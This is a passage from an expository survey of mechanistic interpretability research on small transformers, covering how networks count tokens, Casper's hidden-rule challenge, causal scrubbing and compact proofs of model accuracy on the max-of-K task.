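$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If each network is always closer to its own variant, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. If the comparisons split evenly, $s = n$ and the score is 1, meaning the two networks are indistinguishable by this measure.

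Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count duplicates. They turned each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely two methods were related.

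Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, another family of language models, on indirect object identification. Other researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, which they explain only tentatively. The test also depends on knowing which components are safe to change, which they took from the published circuits. If several circuits fit one network, choosing a different one could change the score.

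These methods use different standards for "the same algorithm". The table applies those standards to modular addition, and several entries are inferences from the definitions, not experimental results.

| What has to match | Two clocks with different frequencies | A clock and a pizza with the same frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and dependence on $a-b$ (Zhong and colleagues) | Same | Different |
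| Shape of the neurons' inputs at one frequency (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) | Same | Same |
| Use of approximate cosets (McCracken and colleagues) | Same | Same |
| Rotations within a core tested by ablation (Schiffman) | Same mechanism, different rotations | Probably the same |
| Activations related by a linear map (Sun and Toneva) | Probably different | Depends on the layer |

The two clocks probably fail Sun and Toneva's test because no linear map turns a circle at frequency 14 into one at frequency 35. Neighbouring numbers on one circle can be far apart on the other. Each network would therefore be much closer to its own variants than to the other network, even though the same trigonometric identities describe both.

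## Recovering how small transformers count (2024 and 2025)

In modular addition, changing the attention layer could change the algorithm a network learned. The same happens with the histogram task, where the two possible algorithms are simple enough to build by hand. Behrens and colleagues built both, then examined trained networks using attention patterns, embedding overlaps and sweeps of the feed-forward layer. Combining these methods matters because in one of the networks the attention pattern alone suggests the wrong algorithm.

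### Six versions of one layer

The networks differ in where the attention weights come from. In the fixed-mixing models (lin), the weights are a learned matrix that stays the same for every input. In the dot-product models (dot), the network computes the weights from queries and keys. The BOS models (bos) do the same but start every sequence with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Each design comes with and without softmax ("sftm"). The table gives the number of hidden neurons that the hand-built solutions need for a 32-letter alphabet when the embeddings have at least 32 dimensions.

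| Source of the attention weights | Without softmax | With softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed matrix | lin: 32 | lin+sftm: 32 |
| Queries and keys | dot: 1 | dot+sftm: 32 |
| Queries and keys, with BOS | bos: 1 | bos+sftm: 1 |

### Counting by comparing letters

The one-neuron solutions use relation-based counting. Attention compares each letter with all the others, and the results add up along one direction shared by every letter.

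The simplest case has a BOS token and no softmax. Let the letters' embeddings have length 1 and be at right angles, and let the BOS embedding be their sum. BOS then has an inner product of 1 with every letter. If the attention weights are simply inner products, a B gives a weight of 1 to BOS, 1 to each B and 0 to everything else. In [A, B, D, D, B, B], with BOS in front, the mixed token at each B is

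$$e_B + (e_{BOS} + 3e_B) = e_{BOS} + 4e_B$$

The hidden neuron takes the inner product of this vector with $e_{BOS}$. In an alphabet of three letters, $e_{BOS}$ has an inner product of 3 with itself, so the result is 3 + 4 = 7. A bias of −4 reduces it to 3, the number of Bs. The same neuron gives 2 at each D and 1 at the A.

The output layer still has to turn this number, $\gamma$, into a choice between separate answers. It can do so by giving each possible count $c$ a score that is a straight line in $\gamma$:

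$$c\,\gamma - \frac{c^2}{2}$$

The lines for $c-1$ and $c$ cross at $c-\tfrac12$, so the highest score always belongs to the count nearest to $\gamma$.

Without softmax, the network doesn't even need BOS. It can use the embeddings described earlier, in which all letters share one long vector. With 32 letters, equal letters have an inner product of 35 and different ones 34. Every letter contributes 1 unit along the shared direction, multiplied by its attention weight, and the residual connection adds another unit. At a B, the total is

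$$3\times 35 + 3\times 34 + 1 = 208$$

Adding a bias of −205 leaves 3. The total is 207 at a D and 206 at the A, so the same bias works everywhere, leaving 2 at a D and 1 at the A.

Centring the embeddings would remove the component that this solution uses to count. Subtracting the average embedding is a common way to make overlaps easier to read, and here it would correctly show that the letters are otherwise almost at right angles. But it would also set every letter's component along the shared direction to exactly zero. With the centred embeddings as input to the network, the hidden neuron would receive the same input for every sequence. Layer normalisation could cause similar damage inside a network, because it removes each vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). That is the counting direction if each letter's own vector is a single 1 among zeros, although a network could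 use a different one.

### Counting from an inventory

In inventory-based counting, the feed-forward layer does the comparison, with one neuron for each letter of the alphabet. Attention only has to add up the sequence, so fixed weights are enough.

For a sequence of six letters, let every position give every position a weight of 1/6. Attention then produces the same vector everywhere:

$$\tfrac16 e_A + \tfrac36 e_B + \tfrac26 e_D$$

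The residual connection adds the position's own embedding. Each neuron takes the inner product of the mixed token with its letter's embedding, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero.

| Letter at the position | A neuron | B neuron | D neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3/6 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2/6 |

At a B, the B neuron receives 1 + 3/6 − 1 = 3/6. The A neuron receives 1/6 − 1 and the D neuron receives 2/6 − 1. ReLU sets both to zero. The threshold leaves only the neuron for the letter on the residual connection active, so the output layer only has to multiply its value by 6.

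The dot-product model with softmax can use the same neurons. Its mixed tokens are those of the first worked example, with 1.352 of $e_A$ at the A, 1.576 of $e_D$ at a D and 1.731 of $e_B$ at a B. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.352, 0.576 and 0.731. These values aren't proportional to the counts, but for a fixed sequence length each count has its own value, so the output layer can map each value to its count.

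### What softmax prevents

It may seem strange that the dot-product model with softmax needs an inventory, since its attention can compare letters perfectly well. The trouble is that the weights in each row add up to 1. Suppose every letter has a component of 1 along a shared direction. After attention, the mixed token has a component of

$$1 + \sum_j a_{ij}\times 1 = 2$$

along it, whatever the sequence contains. The comparison changes how the weight is divided among the letters, but the shared direction records only the total. Giving letters different components wouldn't help, because the total would then depend on which other letters were present.

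A BOS token avoids this because the letters have to share the attention with something that isn't a letter. Let the relative weights before normalisation be $w_{BOS}$, $w_=$ for an equal letter and $w_{\neq}$ for a different one. If the current letter occurs $k$ times in a sequence of $L$ letters, the BOS token gets a share of

$$\frac{w_{BOS}}{w_{BOS} + k\,w_= + (L-k)\,w_{\neq}}$$

This share changes with $k$ as long as equal and different letters have different weights. In the hand-built model, $w_{BOS}$ and $w_=$ are both 2.718 and $w_{\neq}$ is 1, so the share falls as the count rises. Therefore, one neuron that reads the BOS direction is again enough.

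### Which sizes could learn the task

Behrens and colleagues trained each network for 500 rounds, with 10,000 new sequences per round. Most of their experiments used 32 letters and sequences of length 10. They divided each sequence at random into groups of identical letters so that high counts were common too. If they had drawn each letter independently, about 75% of the letters would have occurred only once, and a network could have scored well by always answering 1.

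When embeddings had at least 32 dimensions, the dot-product model without softmax and both BOS models did well even with very few hidden neurons. The other three designs only came close to perfect accuracy once they had about as many neurons as letters. The hand-built solutions predict these boundaries.

For sequences of length 30, however, trained models did far worse than the hand-built solutions, even in designs for which the task should have been easy. Behrens and colleagues suspect that the greater number of possible sequences makes training harder. Adding a second layer generally improved accuracy a little but did not change the overall pattern.

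Success and failure at different sizes are only indirect evidence about an algorithm. A network with 32 hidden neurons has room for an inventory but may not have learned one, so Behrens and colleagues examined individual networks to check.

### Inside a BOS model

The first network is a BOS model with softmax, 45 numbers per embedding and two hidden neurons. It reached 99.9% accuracy, the highest of the tested networks with two hidden neurons. Its feed-forward layer has 122 parameters. Two neurons can't match 32 letters one by one, so an inventory is already implausible.

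The overlaps between different letters are all about the same, and so are those between letters and BOS. A head that uses these overlaps can therefore treat every pair of different letters alike, as relation-based counting requires.

The attention weight on the BOS token depends on how often the current letter occurs. Unexpectedly, the head gives less weight to copies of the current letter than to different letters, so someone looking for a head that gathers copies would probably dismiss this one.

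The formula for the BOS share shows why the reversal is harmless. The table compares the hand-built weights with an invented example in which the relative weights are 1 for BOS, 0.5 for an equal letter and 2 for a different letter.

| Count in a sequence of 10 | BOS share, hand-built | BOS share, reversed example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.152 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.074 |
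| 10 | 0.091 | 0.167 |

In the reversed example, each extra copy replaces a letter of weight 2 with one of weight 0.5. This lowers the total weight, so the BOS share of attention rises with the count. The network can count either way, so we can infer little from the direction of the preference.

So far, this shows only that the BOS share contains the count. To find out whether the feed-forward layer uses it, Behrens and colleagues cut the layer out and gave it inputs of the form

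$$e_B + \alpha\, e_{BOS} + (1-\alpha)\, e_D$$

As $\alpha$ rose, the predicted count moved through the possible answers. The layer gave the right count at each BOS share that occurred in a real sequence. Repeating the sweep with other letters gave the same result.

In this sweep, the amount of D falls as the amount of BOS rises, so we can't tell from a single plot which of the two the layer responds to. Repeating the sweep with C or E in place of D gives similar results, which shows that the layer responds to BOS and not to D in particular. The inputs are still simpler than real mixed tokens, which can contain many letters at once, but the network's correct answers on real sequences suggest that this simplification is harmless.

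### Inside two inventory models

The second network, which has softmax but no BOS token, uses 32 numbers per embedding and 32 hidden neurons, and reached 99.47% accuracy. Its attention pattern looks like a clear case of relation-based counting, with high weights between equal letters and low weights between different ones. Based on the attention pattern alone, it would seem a better example of that algorithm than the BOS model.

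The sweep contradicts that interpretation. Behrens and colleagues mixed the embeddings of B, C and D in varying amounts and also put one of the three on the residual connection. The prediction depended strongly on how much of that letter was in the mixture and only weakly on the amounts of the others. The layer must therefore be able to pick out the relevant letter, which it couldn't do by using one direction common to all three.

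The values of $\alpha$ at which the answer changed were unevenly spaced, as the hand-built version predicts. In a sequence of length 10 where the current letter appears $k$ times, the share of attention on that letter is $2.718k/(2.718k+10-k)$. This share rises from 0.23 to 0.40 as $k$ goes from 1 to 2, but only from 0.96 to 1 as $k$ goes from 9 to 10.

The third network, which uses fixed mixing with softmax, had an alphabet of 64 letters and 128 hidden neurons, and reached 99.97%. Each position gives roughly 0.1 of its attention to every other position and about 0.08 to itself. The attention grid is the same for every input, so it can't compare letters. The sweep again followed the letter on the residual connection and was largely unaffected by the others. The lower weight on the diagonal differs from the hand-built solution, but it subtracts the same small amount at every position, which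 a bias can offset.

The last two networks have very different attention patterns but nearly the same feed-forward behaviour. Comparing equal letters in attention is therefore compatible with either algorithm, and the algorithms differ in the quantity that the next layer uses.

### How much overlap counting tolerates

When there are fewer dimensions than letters, the embeddings can't all be at right angles, so some letters add to each other's counts. The network can still count perfectly because it only has to round to the nearest whole number.

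Suppose no two letters overlap by more than $M$. In the fixed-mixing model, the B neuron's value, multiplied by $L$, is $k$ plus an error of at most $M$ from each of the $L-k$ other letters. The possible values for a count of $k$ therefore lie between

$$k-(L-k)M \quad\text{and}\quad k+(L-k)M$$

The ranges for $k$ and $k+1$ stay apart if $M < 1/(2(L-k)-1)$. This is strictest at $k=1$, where it gives

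$$M < \frac{1}{2L-3}$$

For $L=10$, the limit is 1/17, or 0.059. The Welch bound then tells us how many dimensions are necessary for overlaps that small:

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{T(2L-3)^2}{T-1+(2L-3)^2} = \frac{32\times 289}{31+289} = 28.9$$

At least 29 dimensions are therefore needed, only three fewer than the number of letters. The true minimum may be higher, since the bound doesn't guarantee that suitable embeddings exist in 29 dimensions. Thirty-one dimensions are certainly enough, because they allow 32 embeddings in which every pair has a cosine of −1/31, or about −0.032.

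Dot-product attention can tolerate much more overlap if the network also has an inventory. Suppose C overlaps with B by 0.3. At a B, attention gives C only 0.3 times the weight of another B, and C's embedding then matches the B neuron by only 0.3. Each C therefore adds 0.09 to the count instead of 0.3. Because the overlap enters twice, the limit becomes

$$M^2(L-1) < 1$$

For $L=10$, $M$ must be below 1/3, and the Welch bound gives

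$$d \;\ge\; \frac{T(L-1)}{T-1+(L-1)} = \frac{288}{40} = 7.2$$

or at least 8 dimensions, again provided that suitable embeddings exist. The squared errors are never negative, so this model can only overcount, which may be why some of the trained networks with small embeddings do.

With one hidden neuron and no softmax, the advantage disappears. The neuron reads the shared direction, along which all letters have the same component, so an overlap enters only once, through attention. The limit is again close to 1/17, and the shared direction needs its own dimension, which brings the minimum to 30 dimensions.

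Softmax with a BOS token tolerates the most. Its hand-built solution writes each letter's number in binary, which takes six digits for 32 letters, and scales these vectors to length 1. Two more dimensions serve the BOS token, so the formula gives

$$d \;\ge\; \lceil \log_2(T+1)\rceil + 2 = 6 + 2 = 8$$

This formula and the one for dot-product attention with an inventory both give 8 for this setting, where the published text prints 7.

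Some pairs of the binary vectors have a cosine of 0.913, which would make the other methods fail. But softmax responds to differences between scores, and larger query weights can magnify those differences. If the scores are multiplied by $\kappa$, a letter with an overlap of 0.913 gets $\exp(-0.087\kappa)$ times the weight of an identical letter. The counts remain distinguishable if nine such letters together weigh less than one identical letter, which a $\kappa$ of 26 achieves. In principle, four dimensions would be enough, with all 32 letters on a quarter of a circle. But neighbouring letters would then have a cosine of 0.9995, and $\kappa$ would have to be about 4,500. Behrens and colleagues point out that such constructions need increasingly precise arithmetic.

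| Model | Hidden neurons | Minimum dimensions for 32 letters and length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixing | 32 | 29 |
| Dot product without softmax, with or without BOS | 1 | 30 |
| Dot product without softmax, with or without BOS | 32 | 8 |
| Dot product with softmax and BOS | 1 | 8 |
| Dot product with softmax, no BOS | 32 | 8 |

The last entry is less certain than the others. Its proof reuses the binary embeddings and the large $\kappa$, but gets the count from the attention on the current letter instead of the attention on BOS. With $\kappa = 26$, a single B among nine letters whose embeddings are orthogonal to its own gets almost all the attention. Two Bs among eight copies of a letter whose embedding overlaps theirs by 0.913 together get only about 0.71. The smaller count produces the larger value, so the attention on B doesn't determine the count. Other weights might still solve the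 task at this size, but the published proof doesn't supply them.

Behrens and colleagues report that trained networks succeed at sizes close to these limits. The sizes they tried included 8, 12, 16, 23 and 32, so the experiments can't distinguish a minimum of 29 from one of 30 or 32. They also trained networks with frozen random embeddings. Below 32 dimensions, these networks did worse than those with trainable embeddings, especially the BOS models with softmax. The low overlaps in the trained networks therefore result from training, and the networks need them.

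### When both algorithms fit

A model that can count with one neuron can also count with an inventory if it has 32 neurons. For example, at a token B in the BOS model, the BOS share and the amount of B both depend on the count, so the feed-forward layer could use either to get the count.

The singular values of $W_1$ were the main evidence about which one it reads, but they were inconclusive. Some BOS models with softmax had singular values much like those of the inventory-only networks. Behrens and colleagues suggest that these models may combine the two methods, and leave open whether training tends to produce the inventory when there is room for one. The best accuracy of the dot-product model without softmax fell from 100% to 99% once it had enough neurons for an inventory. The two methods may have interfered with each other, or the model may just have been harder to train.

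A BOS token doesn't determine how a network counts either. Without softmax, the network can set the BOS embedding to zero and count with the direction shared by the letters, as it would if there were no BOS token.

Holding the BOS component of the mixed token at its average, while leaving the letters' amounts alone, could show which method a particular network uses. A network that relies on the BOS share should then miscount, while one that relies on an inventory should still count correctly. Behrens and colleagues worked mainly by inspecting components and did not report this test. If a network used both methods, fixing only one signal might have little effect on its counting, so the test would need to fix each signal separately and then both together.

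### The same two algorithms at larger sizes

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) arrived at nearly the same division in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* Their task is to count how often the last token occurs in a sequence. The "histogram" solution is an inventory, and they prove it works at any sequence length if the embedding has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. The "CountAttend" solution compares tokens in attention and works with far fewer dimensions.

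CountAttend can count using softmax without a BOS token because Yehudai and colleagues add position vectors, in which one coordinate marks the last position. If attention falls only on copies of the last token and that token occurs $c$ times, the marked position gets a weight of $1/c$. The count can be recovered from this weight, as it could from the weight on a BOS token. The argument that softmax can't count without a BOS token therefore applies to networks in which no position is marked.

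Yehudai and colleagues also find that CountAttend needs a feed-forward layer whose width grows in proportion to the sequence length, whereas the counting models of Behrens and colleagues need one neuron. Part of the reason is that CountAttend must output a single number, so it has to compute $c$ from $1/c$, and a ReLU layer can only approximate this curve with straight pieces. The models of Behrens and colleagues choose between labels and have a separate output score for every count, so their output layer grows with sequence length instead. Proportional growth in CountAttend's feed-forward layer also seems to be more than is needed if the output is rounded to the nearest whole number. A single straight piece can cover all the counts from 81 to 99 with an error below ½, which suggests that about $\sqrt{n}$ pieces are enough for sequences of length $n$.

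The two papers also seem to disagree about overlap, but the formulas above reconcile their results because tolerance to overlap depends on sequence length. Yehudai and colleagues describe a sharp change when the vocabulary becomes larger than the embedding dimension, while Behrens and colleagues find perfect solutions with embedding dimensions well below the vocabulary size. The minimum embedding dimensions for 32 letters and 32 hidden neurons are listed below.

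| Sequence length | Fixed mixing | Dot product without softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | 29 | 8 |
| 30 | 32 | 16 |
| 100 | 32 | 25 |

For a pure inventory, rounding no longer gives an advantage by length 30, and the minimum equals the size of the alphabet. Comparing letters in attention delays this but doesn't prevent it.

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any algorithm. They take the two tokens whose embeddings are closest together and compare two inputs, each a long run of one of these tokens followed by the same final token. The inputs are almost the same, but the right answers differ by the length of the run, so the network must magnify a small difference into a large one. For a given dimension, the small difference shrinks as the vocabulary grows. In the hand-built model with binary embeddings, $\kappa$ provides the magnification.

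They trained standard transformers on sequences of 50 to 200 tokens. Performance declined as the vocabulary grew, and larger embeddings delayed the decline. They describe the decline as happening "steadily", which fits a gradual loss of tolerance better than a sharp threshold. Networks trained on sequences of length 50 failed on longer ones. They didn't examine which algorithm the networks had learned, and suggest this as work for mechanistic interpretability.

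Without position information or a BOS token, a layer with softmax gives the same result for [A, B] and [A, B, A, B], because repeating the whole sequence doesn't change the average. The two inventory networks above can convert shares into counts only because every sequence has ten letters.

### What later counting studies add

The models of Behrens and colleagues have no layer normalisation. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, studied its effect on a single attention head with no feed-forward layer, which counts the spaces in a text. A boundary token at the end of the text plays the part of BOS. If the boundary token has $\gamma$ times the attention weight of one character, their basic solution for $n$ spaces and $m$ letters outputs

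$$\frac{\gamma\, n}{n+m+\gamma}$$

This is always slightly below $n$ (unless $n$ is 0), and it rounds to $n$ only if $\gamma$ is very large. Texts of up to 10 characters require a $\gamma$ of nearly 200, and in general $\gamma$ must grow with the square of the maximum text length $L$. The learned vectors must therefore become longer in proportion to $L$.

Layer normalisation can raise or lower the necessary vector length. With a basic version after attention, this length grows as $L^{3/2}$, but with a learned scale it grows only as $L^{3/4}$. A basic version before attention limits the scores, so no weights are good enough beyond a certain text length. In training experiments, the necessary length grew as predicted in networks without normalisation and in those with the basic version after attention. Training didn't confirm the predicted advantage of the learned scale, and at the largest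 sizes it fell well short of what the hand-built solution can do.

The output layer alone can greatly change how a network represents counts. Shaffy and colleagues trained the same attention layer, followed by normalisation, once to output a number and once to choose between labels. Normalisation puts the counts on an arc. The network that outputs a number squeezed all the counts from 0 to 1,000 into 0.0002 radians, where the arc is almost straight. The network that chooses between labels spread them over 1.7 radians, since the counts only have to be distinguishable.

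Other work confirms that an attention pattern may reveal little. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trains a two-layer transformer to read 16 tokens and then write out their counts one after another. Only the first layer's attention was consistently interpretable across runs, and it mostly connected each output position with the corresponding input token. This pattern shows how the network finds the token it has to count, but not how it counts. A BOS token can also take part in counting without holding the answer. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) builds a transformer that predicts tokens from how often they followed a similar context. It uses BOS to add a small fixed amount to the counts, so that a few observations don't make the prediction too confident.

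A further problem with large language models is that their activations can contain the correct count even when they output a wrong one. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven chat models how many items were in a list of 3 to 15 words. Unlike the histogram task, this means counting all the items rather than the copies of one. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe (a simple formula fitted to the activations) recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% when the labels were shuffled.

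The errors also had different causes. Two of the model families tended to answer odd-length lists with a nearby even number. Scaling the output of a late feed-forward layer by −0.5 corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen models, but only 5.5% in a Gemma model that made the same kind of error. In one Qwen test, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

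## Testing an explanation by proof and by estimate (2023 to 2026)

Before Behrens and colleagues examined their counting networks, they knew the task and had built two candidate algorithms by hand. Most of the work so far began with similar knowledge, so it is hard to tell how well the methods would work without it. Since 2023, researchers have tried stricter tests. In some, the investigator isn't told what the network was meant to learn. In others, the investigator must use the explanation to calculate a number, such as a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, that can be compared with the actual value.

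### A network with a hidden rule

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes, and challenged readers to recover the rule behind the labels. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), he complained that researchers in the field usually picked tasks that suited their methods. He therefore wrote a deliberately awkward rule. For numbers $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 112, the rule computes a score as follows.

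1. Start at 0, and add 3 if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$.
2. Subtract 2 if $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$.
3. Round $x^{1.5}$ down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5 and add the result.
4. Add 5.5 if the score is now below −3 and $y < 133 - x$.

The label is 1 if the score is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. For $x = 16$, the third step contributes −5, and the label is 1 when $y$ is between 2 and 48. In a picture with one row for each $x$, the third step produces irregular stripes and the first two produce curved boundaries.

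Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who answered the challenge as a team, first held every attention pattern at its average over all inputs. This lowered the network's accuracy only from 98.6% to 92.7%, so they ignored the variation in attention. With fixed attention, the mixed token at the last position is a constant plus one vector that depends on $x$ and another that depends on $y$. Only two of its directions mattered much. Along each, the network adds a number stored for $x$ to a number stored for $y$. The feed-forward layer mainly checks whether both sums exceed their thresholds, and the network outputs 1 if they do.

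Four lists of numbers, two for $x$ and two for $y$, reproduced 91.5% of the full network's answers. Nothing in the lists looks like a square root or a remainder. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that the network had memorised its training labels in compressed form and filled in the gaps between them, so nobody could recover the original rule from its weights.

Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He had asked for the rule and received a mechanism, with an argument that the network didn't contain the rule. He accepted this because he thought the analysis was thorough and left little room for improvement. He still wanted to know why the network made mistakes near the curved boundaries although it had learned the stripes well. He also concluded that networks may often interpolate between examples instead of learning a program, in which case the tidy algorithm for modular addition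 is a poor guide to what researchers will find in other networks. A single network trained on an awkward rule is weak evidence for that general conclusion, but it shows that a network can be accurate without containing the rule that generated its labels.

Another researcher later found more order in the same network. Four of its 1,024 hidden neurons were enough to match 98.7% of its answers. Each of the four pushed a whole row of the picture, or one end of a row, towards one label. On this account, the network learns what kind of row each $x$ has and roughly where the label changes. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the network could still use interpolation to find where the label changes.

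Blind tests of this kind have continued. In three later challenges, Acelas asked for a labelling function or a file of weights, and a program scored the submissions on held-out inputs. Automatic scoring like this checks only the outputs. Bau Lab released a new small network most months in 2026 in its *Mech Interp Puzzles*, including one that predicts how many different symbols a sequence contains.

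### Swapping what should be interchangeable

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn checked their account with causal scrubbing, a form of resample ablation described in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). An explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable. If it is right, swapping them should leave the network's performance unchanged.

Suppose a network reads three numbers, and a proposed explanation is that activation A records whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, and D records whether at least one of them is. Under this explanation, the third number and activation C are irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the experimenter may replace A with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. B's replacement value must come from an input whose second number is above 3, which rules out (8, 0, 4), while C's can come from any input. The method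 works backwards from the output and makes every permitted swap at once, choosing the replacement inputs at random. Averaging over many runs gives a single score for the whole explanation.

In Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's case, about 94% of the network's labels stayed the same after the swaps. Redwood Research got lower scores for two of its own explanations. One concerned a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. On a scale where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, two versions that spelled out how some of the attention heads did their checks scored 88% and 84%, and a version that spelled out all of them scored 72%. The other explanation, the simple account of induction heads, scored 35% in a two-layer language model, which means it left out more than half of what made the heads useful. The score rose to 86% once the researchers allowed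 the heads to match three consecutive tokens instead of one and added several more routes for information.

A high score supports an explanation less strongly than a low score counts against it. Different explanations can all pass if we score only the answers, as with the two explanations of the earlier two-input network. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It allows swaps only when a feature has exactly the same value, which makes continuous quantities hard to test.

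Averaging can also hide mistakes. Suppose the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, but the network outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. If we falsely explain it as outputting the second bit, the first bit shouldn't matter, so we can replace it at random. The network is still right half the time, and the explanation gets a perfect score. Looking at the loss on individual inputs would expose the error. The method also tests only whether an explanation is faithful, so an explanation can pass without being informative. For example, according to the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, one can always rewrite part of a network as a lookup table.

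### A guaranteed minimum accuracy

A random swap shows what happens in typical cases, but a proof has to cover the worst case. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

The task, max-of-K, is to output the largest of $K$ numbers. In the main experiments, $K$ is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The transformers have one layer with one attention head, 32-dimensional embeddings and no feed-forward layer. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and their accuracy averaged 99.92%.

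In the QK table, the attention score hardly depends on the query, which is the last number in the sequence. The score rises by about 1.24 each time the number receiving attention goes up by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. In the OV table, diagonal entries are on average 21.7 higher than off-diagonal ones, so the head copies what it attends to. The direct path and the position embeddings contribute little.

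For the sequence [10, 25, 24, 7], these averages give 25 a weight of about 0.775 and 24 a weight of about 0.225. The logit for 25 is then ahead by about $0.55 \times 21.7$, or 12, and the network answers correctly. In the harder sequence [24, 24, 25, 24], the three 24s together get a weight of 0.466 and the 25 gets 0.534, so the lead shrinks to about 1.5. The direct path typically contributes entries of about 2.5, enough to overturn that lead. The explanation "attend to the largest number and copy it" is not enough alone to predict the network's answer in such cases.

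Gross and colleagues construct a proof in two parts. They first show by hand that a certain calculation, applied to any weights, never gives a result above the network's true accuracy. They then run it on a particular network. The length of the proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

Running the network on every input is the simplest such proof. It gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about $2^{47}$ operations and uses no understanding at all. A second proof uses the fact that the network consists of a direct path, a QK table and an OV table. Leave position aside, and let $q$ be the last number, $m$ the largest and $c$ a wrong answer. If $s$ is the attention score and $D$ the table for the direct path, the network prefers $m$ to $c$ exactly when

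$$\sum_j e^{s(q,\,x_j)}\Big(\mathrm{OV}_{x_j,m}-\mathrm{OV}_{x_j,c}+D_{q,m}-D_{q,c}\Big) > 0$$

This sum is the difference between the two logits multiplied by softmax's denominator, which is always positive. It has one term per position, so for a sequence that contains $m$, $q$ and two other numbers $a$ and $b$, it is the average of the sums for two simpler sequences, one with $a$ twice and one with $b$ twice. If the network is right on both of those, it must be right on the original sequence, so checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough.

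Gross and colleagues deal with position by assuming the least favourable order. The calculation takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than running the model on every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. The guarantee is lower than the true accuracy because the calculation counts a sequence as wrong whenever it cannot rule out a mistake.

### Why understanding shortens a proof

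There are still about $64^3$ triples of numbers to check. To check fewer cases, the calculation must consider at most two numbers at a time, which requires the details of the explanation. Scores rise steadily with size, so any number well below the maximum gets very little attention. Gross and colleagues can therefore treat all such numbers as one case and assume that each does the most damage any of them could. The direct path is weak, so they can also use its worst effect over all last numbers instead of checking each one.

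The guarantee is almost worthless if it simply adds up the worst case of each part of the network. Suppose one part contributes $y$ to the right answer's lead and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ is 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but adding the separate worst cases gives $0 - 10 = -10$, because it uses $y = 0$ for the first part and $y = 10$ for the second. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this error by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases.

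They ran 102 proof strategies on all 151 networks: one exhaustive proof, one that checks triples, and 100 variants of the shorter kind. The table gives average results for some of the strategies. The last column shows how many numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, which is a measure of what the explanation leaves open. All counts are rounded to powers of 2.

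| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Triples of numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Pairs of numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Pairs, without moving the averages | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Pairs, with a simplified QK table | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Pairs, with a simplified QK table and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% | $2^{13}$ |

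The first entry in the last column is the number of scores computed, 64 for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The second is roughly the number of entries in the three $64\times 64$ tables. Each further fact about the network removes cases from the calculation, so proofs that use more understanding are shorter. Gross and colleagues found no way to avoid multiplying out the whole OV table, and they connect this remaining work with a gap in their explanation, which doesn't cover how a head with 32 dimensions copies 64 different numbers.

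Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees overall, because every simplification discards some information about the network. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the simplification fitted the network more closely. Many of the proofs replace the QK table with the largest component of its singular value decomposition. That component was about 620 times as large as the next one, with a standard deviation of 130 between networks. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, networks with a ratio 130 higher had guarantees about 2.6 percentage points closer to their true accuracy, and the ratio explained 41% of the variance. This supports the idea that guarantees can be used to grade explanations, though the effect is modest.

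The proofs also work for longer inputs. For $K = 20$, running every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, but the proof that checks triples took less than two minutes. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%, compared with 94.1% for $K = 5$. Testing a few thousand random sequences would give a closer estimate of the accuracy, but it wouldn't show how the network works. Gross and colleagues value the proofs mainly as a measure of how well the network is understood.

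### Small errors that add up

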